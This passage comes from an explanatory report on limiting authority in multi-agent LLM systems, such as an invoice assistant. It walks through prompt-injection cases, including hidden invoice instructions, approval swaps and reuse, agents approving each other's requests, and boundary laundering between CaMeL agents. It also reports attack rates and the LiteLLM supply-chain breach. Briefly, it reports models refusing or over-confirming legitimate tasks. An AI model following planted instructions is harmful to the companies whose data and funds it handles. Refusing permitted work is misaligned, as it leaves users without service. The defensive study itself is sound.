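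The union derivation is valid, but it assumes that each worker's permissions are a subset of the orchestrator's. That premise doesn't apply here, because workers get their permissions from the server, which applies rules set by the company. *RFC 8693* doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one and leaves that to the server's policy. Some component must still be able to grant everything the workers need, but it can be the server, or a gateway that issues credentials, instead of a language model that reads suppliers' invoices.

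*Provable Authority* describes a system that checks an agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human delegates, then issues a credential valid for one transaction. Because the agent gets its authority from the record, it doesn't need a more powerful agent above it to supply that authority.

Token exchange is less convenient in some ways than a single grant. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens workers have already received. A system can add that feature or keep the tokens short-lived. In the specification's example, the new token lasts 60 seconds, which limits the damage but is long enough for a bank transfer.

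The new token can also list the earlier agents in the chain. An auditor can use that history, but the service receiving the token must ignore it when deciding whether to grant access. If the company discovers that its orchestrator is following an attacker's instructions, the bank can't refuse a transfer just because the orchestrator appears in the token's history, so the company has to stop the authorisation server from issuing the token.

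### When a right to request is a right to cause

Supporters of broad authority can reply using Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. If the authorisation server approves every request that comes from a known worker and refers to a real employee, and the payment agent does whatever it is told, the orchestrator can still cause any payment by asking for it. In that case, they argue, token exchange has improved the records but left the orchestrator's realised authority unchanged.

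The hidden request in the paper supplier's invoice could still succeed. The ledger agent would get a valid token because the employee is allowed to see the open accounts, and the mail agent would get one because the employee is allowed to write to suppliers. Nothing in either agent's token request would show the server that the supplier had prompted it.

The orchestrator can therefore bring about anything it can request, except what the server or the workers refuse. If they refuse nothing, requesting access leads to the same outcomes as holding it. The reply is right about such systems, and a company that installs token exchange without deciding what the server should refuse has gained less than it may think.

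Requesting a bank token still differs from holding one in two ways, the first of which concerns theft. An attacker who copies a usable bank token from the orchestrator's memory can use it elsewhere. An attacker who copies only the employee's token must also impersonate the payment agent to exchange it for a bank token, provided that the server checks the identity of whoever requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

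The second difference is that an orchestrator with its own bank credential can bypass the payment agent by calling the bank directly. If the payment agent refuses to pay suppliers who aren't on an approved list, that stops the orchestrator only if it has to pay through the agent. Lending authority has the same weakness, because the lender keeps a usable copy of what it lends.

The effectiveness of the server's refusals depends on where it gets its facts. A rule that allows payment only against an unpaid order would stop most payments that could result from a forged invoice, as long as the server looks up the order itself. If it relies on the orchestrator's claim that an order exists, the rule provides no independent check. *Provable Authority* requires evidence from an identified source and checks that the evidence is still current each time an agent uses its authority.

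Token exchange also needs an authorisation server that recognises the worker. Within one company, this mostly means registering the worker. It is harder when the worker belongs to another firm, because the server has no record of that firm's agents. A macaroon avoids the problem, because the service that issued the original token can check any added restrictions without knowing who added them. An orchestrator that holds the whole task's authority is therefore hardest to replace when work is delegated across company boundaries, which is also when the company knows least about the agents that will borrow that authority.

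## The case for dividing authority so that no agent can act alone

Token exchange keeps the bank's credential away from the orchestrator, but any payment the orchestrator requests still goes through unless someone refuses it. Designers who favour divided authority therefore add a second party to refuse bad requests.

### Launch crews, bank clerks and account books

When the crew of a US Minuteman missile site receives a launch order, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also holds one of two launch keys. They have to turn the keys together, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

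This two-person rule protects against an accidental or malicious launch by one individual. Air Force policy also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong or unauthorised, a requirement that is easy to forget when the second party is software.

Two officers could still conspire, so a crew in another control centre must also verify the order and turn its keys. A conspiracy then needs four people instead of two. But extra keys don't help if the order itself is a mistake, because the crews only check that it is authentic and nobody checks the president's decision to give it.

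Banks use a similar rule called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. A checker who compares the entry with the paperwork can catch a mistyped sum. A maker who wants to steal has to deceive or recruit the checker, and if the two collude, the rule offers little protection.

Clark and Wilson brought separation of duties into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They wanted to keep records correct, which matters more to most businesses than secrecy, the military's concern. In their model, employees can change the accounts only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Someone must certify that each program leaves the accounts in a valid state, and that person may not run it, so a dishonest programmer who certifies a fraudulent program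 needs somebody else to run it. Each program also logs enough to reconstruct what it did, which helps investigators if two people commit fraud together.

A company can separate duties permanently, so that one clerk only prepares vouchers and another only issues cheques. It can also separate them case by case, so that a clerk may do both jobs but may never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The second version is more flexible, but a list of each clerk's permissions isn't enough to enforce it, because the system also needs a record of who prepared each voucher.

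### Counting credentials instead of agents

Two agents may not be independent in the way two clerks are, because they may share a password. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, therefore count independent holders of credentials instead of agents. Their example is a $100 expense claim that the company has not approved. One agent may pass on a message saying that the company has approved it, another may sign the approval, and a third may ask the payment tool to pay, but only the signature carries authority.

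For an action x, let Q(x) be the collection of groups whose signatures are enough to authorise it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in Q(x).

The cut is the number of signers an attacker has to control to get a false claim approved. It is 1 if any one signer can approve a payment, and 2 if the company requires any two of three signers.

This holds only if each signer controls its own credential and honest signers refuse to sign claims they can't support. If the invoice orchestrator keeps a copy of the approver's key for convenience, an attacker needs to take over only the orchestrator, even though the policy requires two signers.

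Zhu and colleagues gave four models requests that came with invalid approvals. Nemotron 3 Super asked the tool to carry out the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because the researchers built it so that ordinary code checked every approval first. That result therefore doesn't measure the models' behavior, but the experiment shows why a company shouldn't rely on the requesting agent to notice a bad approval.

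In another test, which used only Llama, false claims got through every time the attacker controlled enough signers and never when it controlled fewer. A complete set of signatures proves only that the right parties agreed, so the claim can still be false.

Requiring more signers may also stop legitimate work. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of the actions that were justified.

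### Jing's four roles

The fullest test of separated duties for agents is in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026). Jing, an independent researcher, built a system for an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent outputs. The attacker can't change the approval rules or the log, which are stored where the agent can't write.

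The system has four roles, loosely modelled on the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and carried out government orders. A planner proposes actions. A policy gate, ordinary software with 17 rules, decides whether to allow them. An executor holds the privileges and runs what the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

Suppose the agent wants to delete some old files with a short script.

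1. The planner saves the script and submits a request to run it. The request can be an ordinary command or a structured record that gives the type of operation, the full file paths and the other details in fixed fields. The structured form means the gate doesn't have to interpret a command line, where an attacker can write the same operation in many disguised ways.
2. The gate checks the request against its rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person has to approve the action on the spot, and the system treats silence as a refusal. The gate also records a digest of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
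3. The executor computes the digest again. If it matches and nobody has used the approval before, the executor runs the script and records that the approval is spent.
4. The auditor later reads the log of requests, decisions and results, and reports anything unresolved.

Jing added the digest and the single-use limit after earlier versions failed. The first version tied approval to the description of an action and ignored the contents of the file. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace it with a harmful one and have the executor run that. Jing tried seven such swaps against a decoy file, and two deleted it. Once approval covered the script's exact bytes, none of the seven ran.

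A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. The executor records each use itself, because if another component had that job and failed, a used approval would look unused.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running many agents on one computer, applies the same rule to building software. One agent writes and compiles the code but can't run the finished program. A second agent can run it, but can't change it and can write only to an empty output folder. A planted instruction may lead the first agent to write harmful code, but the program doesn't run until someone hands it to the second agent.

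In one version of this design, the parent agent makes the handover. That protects the system from a compromised builder but not from a compromised orchestrator. *L3M* uses a stronger check for the files that control a build. A person approves the exact bytes with a command that no agent can run, and any later edit cancels the approval.

### What the four roles achieved

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter or reuse something already approved, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Jing ran it on eight versions of the system, from no protection to the full deployed design. The main attack success rate covers 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five would not have run on Windows.

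| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% (51) | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| All four roles and the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The last improvement, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox. This feature of the computer limits where a program can write, no matter how the attacker phrases the command. Jing acknowledges that crediting the four roles with this improvement would overstate their effect. A sandbox is a form of least privilege, and it would also restrict an agent that planned, approved and ran its own actions.

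The attempts to alter or reuse approved actions provide better evidence for dividing the work. When the executor began checking the file itself, the system blocked 90.3% of these attempts, up from 61.3%. Disguised attacks succeeded as often as before, because the gate had already approved those files and nobody altered them afterwards.

The wrong refusals also came from the sandbox. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Jing first counted 11 refusals, then removed five because they involved read-only tasks that the real sandbox would have permitted.

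These figures count every "ask" as if the action went ahead, because Jing assumes the agent might approve its own request. A careful person answering those questions could stop more attacks. The 7.7% rate also doesn't apply to every kind of danger. Jing separately reports that the deployed version wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations, down from 31.1% for the gate that checks only the text of commands.

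### Telling the model to ask first

Telling a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous would be easier than dividing authority, but it did not stop most dangerous operations in Jing's test. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

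One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and let every dangerous operation through. The other two asked for confirmation even before legitimate deletions. The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

The 78.1% figure probably overstates how often the models disobeyed. Jing's convention of counting "ask" as "go ahead" applies here too, so a model that followed the instruction and asked for approval could still count as permitting the operation. This is a fair way to measure the risk when nobody is there to answer, but it measures obedience poorly.

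The instruction also interfered less with ordinary work, since at most one of 30 harmless tasks failed to go ahead, compared with six of 54 under the full system. But the models and the full system were tested on different sets of cases, so these rates show only the general direction of the trade-off.

### How far to trust the numbers

Jing's 7.7% figure for the 117 disguised attacks comes from a behavioural model, a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would block. Jing ran only the 66 attacks that could test the real sandbox, and 5 of them (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates match partly by luck, because the behavioural model had not predicted success for any of those five.

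One of the five exposed a gap in the sandbox, which stopped programs from deleting files outside the permitted folder only if those files were on the same disk. A command aimed at another disk deleted its target without any warning. Jing also ran the attacks with the sandbox switched off, and in 45 of 88 comparable cases an attack that the sandbox had blocked now ran. The sandbox therefore does protect against attacks, although 7.7% is not a precise estimate of the remaining risk.

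The audit log lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An auditor could therefore have reviewed every record in the log and still missed nearly a third of what happened. Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns.

One author did all of this work on one Windows machine. Jing also excludes collusion between agents from the study, which matters a lot for an orchestrator because it spends most of its time directing other agents.

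### Dividing the payment step

In the invoice assistant, the orchestrator would be the planner. It would submit a payment request with the supplier, the order number and the sum in fixed fields. A gate would look up the order in the ledger and the supplier's account number in the company's register. The gate would allow the payment if everything matched and the sum was below a set limit, and would refuse to pay a supplier who wasn't in the register.

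In the earlier case of the £1,000 invoice and the £100 credit, the orchestrator proposes to pay £900. That doesn't match the order, so the gate returns "ask". Someone in the accounts department, or an approval agent with its own credential, looks at the credit note and approves the payment.

The approval would cover one transfer of £900 to one account for one order. It would have to specify the account number as well as the supplier's name, or a hijacked orchestrator could get approval to pay the paper supplier and then substitute another account. It would also have to work only once, so the orchestrator couldn't use it to pay the same bill twice. The payment agent would compare the transfer with the approval immediately before sending it. Later, the auditor would compare the log with the bank statement.

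This would stop a forged account number on an invoice, but not an attacker who had put a false order in the ledger, because the gate and the approver would both rely on the ledger. They would be in the same position as a launch crew that received an authentic order nobody should have given.

The company also has to separate access to private data from contact with outsiders, because dividing the payment doesn't protect against the hidden request to send a supplier the list of open accounts. *L3M* describes two agents divided this way. One can read private files but can't use the internet, and the other can search the internet but can't read the files. They communicate only by mail. If the first agent's messages total k bytes, outsiders can learn at most 8k bits about the private files, however much the second agent sends out.

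The invoice assistant could use a much smaller channel, in which the orchestrator only chooses one of four standard letters and the mail agent takes the recipient's address from the register. Each choice then carries at most 2 bits, far too little for a list of accounts. An attacker might get around this limit by also encoding information in the timing or number of letters. *L3M* doesn't yet enforce such a limit. Another drawback for the company is that a standard letter can't explain an unusual credit.

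### Agents that approve each other's requests

The main objection to dividing authority among agents is that they may be able to get round the division. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an article by a company that sells risk-management software, points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". In its example, one agent is allowed to draft a payment, another to check its format, and a third to submit any payment that passes the check. Together, these permissions let the agents make a payment that nobody authorised.

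An orchestrator is well placed to approve its own requests. It could draft a payment and tell an approval agent, one of its own workers, to approve it. If the worker obeys, two credentials are involved, but one agent decides how to use both, so an attacker would need to take over only the orchestrator.

GitHub has a rule for a similar situation. Projects on GitHub can require colleagues to approve a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can write these changes too. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asked Copilot for a change can't give one of the required approvals. Otherwise developers could approve their own work by having an agent write it. The same rule in the invoice assistant would stop the employee who requested a payment from approving it.

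Copilot can also be the reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count the same as a colleague's. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Approval lapses if someone later changes the code, much as it does in Jing's system.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The documentation doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count towards the requirement when Copilot also wrote the change. If it can, the value of the review depends largely on whether two copies of an AI model make the same mistakes.

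A more direct problem is that whoever writes a change can also rewrite the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. GitHub has Copilot read those instructions from the proposed version of the code so that developers can test new instructions before adopting them.

Kovrr proposes that no chain of delegation should lead from an agent that proposes actions to one that approves them. For the invoice assistant, this means the orchestrator must not be able to give the approver orders, use the approver's credential or change its instructions. The orchestrator also shouldn't choose the approver, or it could keep asking different approvers until one agreed.

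The orchestrator still has to send the approver a payment request. The safest request has fixed fields and no explanation from the orchestrator, because an explanation may repeat an attacker's reasons for making the payment. The approver should then look up the order and the account number independently.

The orchestrator must also be unable to create an approver. *L3M* enforces attenuation whenever one agent creates another, so if the invoice orchestrator has no permission to approve payments, none of the agents it creates can have it either. But an orchestrator that holds every permission the job requires, as it must when it lends its workers all their authority, can create an approver. A company that wants two parties to agree to a payment therefore has to withhold approval permission from the orchestrator and issue it separately.

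## The case for keeping authority in a gateway outside the agents

If a company has to issue approval permission from outside the orchestrator, it could issue every other permission the same way. Under this fourth answer, no language model has lasting authority of its own. The agents propose actions, and ordinary software that they can't rewrite allows or refuses each one. Jing's policy gate does this for one computer, and token exchange does something similar for credentials. Supporters of a gateway want such a check to cover all of a company's agents.

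The main argument for a gateway is that a program with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same request, whereas the models Jing tested often gave different answers to the same case. A supplier also can't talk such a program into making an exception.

Designers of cloud management systems already work this way. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of language models that help to schedule, configure and repair cloud services. The models mostly interpret requests and suggest options, while conventional software checks what is feasible and carries it out. In one system, a model suggests which machine should run each job and an optimiser then adjusts the suggestion to fit the machines' capacity.

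### How a gateway works in ordinary software

Many large applications consist of microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and call each other over a network. An online shop might have separate services for orders, payments and deliveries. The shop puts a gateway in front of these services, so a customer's refund request goes to the gateway rather than directly to a service.

1. The customer's browser sends the request to the gateway with proof that the customer has logged in.
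2. The gateway checks the proof and refuses the request if it is forged or out of date.
3. The gateway removes any identity information that the browser added and attaches its own signed statement of who the customer is.
4. The gateway looks up which service handles refunds and forwards the request there.
5. The payment service checks the signature, which confirms that the statement came from the gateway, and deals with the request.

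Designers disagree about how much the payment service should check in the last step. If only the gateway controls what each caller may do, the shop has one set of rules to write and audit, and the services stay simple. But a program that gets onto the internal network can then call the payment service directly, without any check. The gateway also has little data about individual records, so it can confirm that someone is a customer but not that a particular order is theirs. A second check in each service deals with both problems, but the rules are then spread across many programs and may become inconsistent.

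*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authorization twice in agent systems. An access gate first establishes who the user is and what they may generally do. The component that runs each tool then checks again just before it acts, because circumstances may have changed since the gate let the request in.

Yu and colleagues tried this on a prototype that analyses investment portfolios and compares proposed trades with a fund's limits. The gate refused a forged login. It admitted a user with a valid login but no right to run calculations, and the tool component then refused them. When a trade broke the fund's limits, the system held it until someone with override rights approved it. It refused approval from the person who had submitted the trade, even when that person had override rights. A gateway that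 checked only roles would have accepted that approval.

### Why an orchestrator can't do the gateway's job

An orchestrator and a gateway both receive requests and pass them to specialists, but a gateway follows fixed rules, while an orchestrator interprets text. Because one sentence in an invoice can change that interpretation, the gateway has to be separate software between the agents and their tools.

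An ordinary gateway would still miss many attacks on agents, because it mainly checks who is calling. When a refund request arrives from a customer's browser, the customer has usually clicked something to send it. An agent can pass the same check while relaying a supplier's hidden instruction. To stop this, the gateway needs information about either what the employee's task requires or where the contents of the request came from. Among designs for agents, Progent supplies the first and CaMeL the second.

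### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every tool call against a list of rules about what the current task requires. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can restrict the details of the call. For example, a rule could allow the payment tool only for payments to the paper company of up to £1,000. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try to finish the job another way.

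Nobody could write such rules in advance for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The model can propose changes to the rules when a tool returns new information. That information may include an attacker's instructions, so allowing these changes seems to bring back the original problem.

Shi and colleagues deal with this by checking each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a list of rules P allows. A new list P′ takes effect automatically only if

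A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The new list needs approval if it allows any call that the old list didn't. An attacker who fools the model can therefore make it request more permissions, but the model can't grant them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the system approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

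In a test system with a coordinator and six workers, Progent put one set of rules around all seven agents and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it.

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can do well against those without being robust. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built an adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo*. A language model writes a planted instruction, gets feedback only on whether it worked, and uses a ranked list of earlier attempts to write a better one. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. The adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent, and the attack success rate against one filter, PIGuard, rose from zero to 28.0%.

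This is good evidence for Progent, although the attacker didn't know which defence it was facing. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defences and a lot of computing power beat many of them more than 90% of the time. They also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action open, as in "deal with this invoice" rather than "pay this invoice if it matches the order".

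Progent depends on having the right rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules during an update. If an update would loosen the rules, the solver triggers a request for approval, which helps only if the person who receives it reads it carefully.

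A change that narrows the rules can also be harmful. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice but doesn't give an account number, so the first rule allows payment to any account. After reading a forged invoice, the model might propose a rule that allows payment only to the forger's account. The solver would accept this rule automatically because it allows fewer payments than the first. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

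### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

A gateway could catch the forged account number if it had a record that the number came from the invoice. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such records. It uses the same pair of privileged and quarantined models as the design that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, but its plan is a Python program that a special interpreter runs.

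1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a program for the whole job, including what to do if the sums don't match.
2. The interpreter runs the program. To get the sum and account number from the invoice, the program calls the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores each result with a label that records where it came from. The privileged model never sees the results.
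4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule could block any payment to an account number that came from an invoice instead of the company's register.

As in the plan-then-execute pattern, a hidden instruction can't add a step, a property called control-flow integrity. But the invoice can still influence which existing steps the program takes. For example, if a forger copies the sum on the order onto the invoice, the program will go on to the payment step.

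In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protection survives when an orchestrator and its workers each use CaMeL. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

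The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as without the attack. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats any message from the orchestrator as a user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. A single set of Progent rules around all three agents would probably have blocked the email, since the user hadn't asked for one.

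They also prove that the problem is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to base an instruction on that data. The agent with the tool can either use the result to instruct a worker below it or return the result to an orchestrator above it, which then bases its next instruction on it. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to handle such requests, as most orchestrators are. CaMeL in each agent therefore can't guarantee safety for every request, though many may still be safe. In all five trials, CaMeL in each agent stopped the data leak from *OMNI-LEAK*.

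The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message to a worker into instructions and data, and the worker's privileged model reads only the instructions. The interpreter blocks any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The labels stay attached to the data, so the company's rules still apply when the worker uses it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among workers under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

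| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
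| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The completion rates for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The model refused the rest, perhaps because it recognised a security test.

Security improved mostly in the older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but these were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which adaptive attackers beat every leading model they tried. The defense also stopped GPT-4.1 from completing more than two-thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do, and GPT-5.5 from completing about a quarter. On a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell less, from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL.

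Most of the failures happened because a fixed plan can't add a step when a tool's result shows that one is needed. In other cases a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the orchestrator's program continued as if nothing was wrong. In the invoice assistant, this could mean checking an invoice against the wrong order.

The researchers also ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so they measured only whether an attacker could add steps, not how well a rule about account numbers would work. Such a rule also depends on correct labels, and the interpreter can get them wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues report another group's finding that a value can keep its "trusted" label even when untrusted data determined it indirectly, by selecting which part of the program ran.

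### The overhead in a working prototype

The prototype that Yu and colleagues built gives some idea of how this division of authority works in a company. A language model chooses the next step, and conventional software controls access, retrieves data and runs the tools. The software, rather than the model, also copies figures from one tool to another, and it rejects any final answer containing a number that wasn't in the request or a tool's result. Over 21 runs, this check sent back four drafts.

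A question about the carbon intensity of a portfolio with four holdings took 27 exchanges between components, and other questions took between 5 and 41. These counts overstate the overhead, because 8 of the 27 exchanges were the requests and results for four calculations that any design would need. Each question took less than a minute, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much time or money the extra checks added. Their prototype also had only one agent and recorded approved trades instead of placing them, so the overhead for an orchestrator with several workers is still unknown.

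### The gateway as a new concentration of authority

The main objection to a gateway is that it moves the concentration of authority without removing it. A gateway must hold every permission it issues, just as an orchestrator must hold every permission it lends, and the gateway may serve every agent in the company. The trade publication Assured (2026) describes sensitive credentials as "collecting around gateways".

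Its example is LiteLLM, open-source software that lets developers reach hundreds of language models through a single interface. Companies run it as a gateway that holds their keys to many model providers. It controls access to models, not to ledgers or banks, but an attacker who takes it over can still get many credentials at once.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

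LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the files after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital (2026) says it took about three hours. The scale is also uncertain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated.

Companies that ran the official packaged version of the gateway were not affected, because it pinned the versions of its components. The victims had installed LiteLLM directly from PyPI or through other software that included it, such as an agent framework. So the March attack is weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears, since attackers could have done much the same with any popular package.

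The second attack is harder to dismiss. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, despite the security improvements made after March. This version also reached the registry for packaged gateways, which had been safe in March. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it.

A gateway can also expose secrets or stop working even when no one is attacking it. LiteLLM reported a bug in March that could write customers' keys into its logs in readable form. In September, a change to how it hid credentials in records of failed requests made those records roughly double in size with every retry. One customer's gateways ran out of memory and crashed in two waves over three days. If the invoice assistant depended on a single gateway, a crash like this would stop every payment.

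Defenders of gateways reply that small, fixed code is much easier to verify than an agent. Progent's solver can prove that a new list of rules allows nothing the old one didn't, and nobody can prove anything comparable about how a language model will respond to an invoice. Programmers can also fix the fault in CaMeL's labels once they know about it, but they have no such fix for prompt injection. Taking over a gateway also requires more access. Anyone who can send an invoice can try to mislead an orchestrator, but the attackers in March needed a way to publish software in LiteLLM's name.

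The reply holds for a small checker, but LiteLLM is large and changes often. It also routes requests, retries failures, tracks spending and keeps logs, and its version number went from 1.82 to 1.107 between the two attacks. Verifying the source code wouldn't have been enough. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public source after the March attack, because the attackers had put it only in the files they uploaded to PyPI. A company would also have to verify that the program it runs matches the checked source.

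A company can reduce the damage from a compromised gateway by keeping credentials out of it. In Yu and colleagues' design, the access gate establishes who is asking, and the component that runs each tool handles that tool's credential. They warn that this division protects a company only if the components also have separate credentials and privileges and can fail independently. For the invoice assistant, the component that makes payments would hold the bank credential and look up the order itself before paying. An attacker who took over the access gate could then impersonate an employee, but couldn't copy the bank credential or pay an invoice with no matching order.

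## Does a failing planner or a failing executor do more harm?

The four answers put safeguards in different places, so choosing between them depends partly on which agent does the most harm when it fails. Studies of systems with only two roles call the orchestrator the planner and the worker the executor. Either can fail because its model is weak, an attacker has misled it, or it makes an ordinary mistake. Experiments on these failures seem to conflict, mostly because the failures they study start in different places. None of the experiments varied how much authority the same orchestrator had, so they compare roles rather than levels of permission.

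### Weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles directly. Its planner has one tool, which can only read the state of the environment, such as a bank account or a calendar. The planner writes numbered steps, and the executor carries them out with tools that can pay bills, send messages or book hotels. The planner can then look at the result and plan again. The 84 user tasks are revised from AgentDojo: 14 in banking, 17 in Slack messaging, 20 in travel, and 33 in email and calendar management.

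Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The system completed about 30% of its tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, and about 49% with the same model as the executor under Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they never gave the weak planner Gemini 2.5 Pro as its executor. Swapping the roles of the same two models is a fairer test, and their results allow this for three pairs.

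| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger model in both roles | Weaker executor only | Weaker planner only | Weaker model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

In the GPT pair, the weak planner lowered the score by more than 20 points, while the weak executor did not lower it at all. In the Gemini pair, both did serious harm, and the seven-point gap between them is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. The DeepSeek pair shows no clear effect in either direction, perhaps because the two models are close in ability.

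Part of the planner's importance comes from the rules of the test. The executor's instructions require it to follow every step of the plan exactly and in order, so even a capable executor has little room to correct a bad plan. GPT-5-nano's plans even led to fewer completed tasks when the stronger GPT-5-mini carried them out. An invoice assistant would depend less on its orchestrator if its payment agent could refuse a payment that doesn't match the order.

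The planner also needs memory, a record of earlier steps in the same task. In a test that allowed more rounds of planning, giving the planner this record raised the completion rate by 11 to 34 percentage points, depending on the models. With GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 69.5% to 86.6%.

Giving the executor a record as well made little difference in the GPT and DeepSeek systems. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion rose again, from 57.5% to 67.6%, and to 79.6% when the two agents shared one record. Dong and colleagues didn't test an executor with memory under a planner without it, so their results don't isolate the effect of executor memory.

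### Attacks on the planner and the executor

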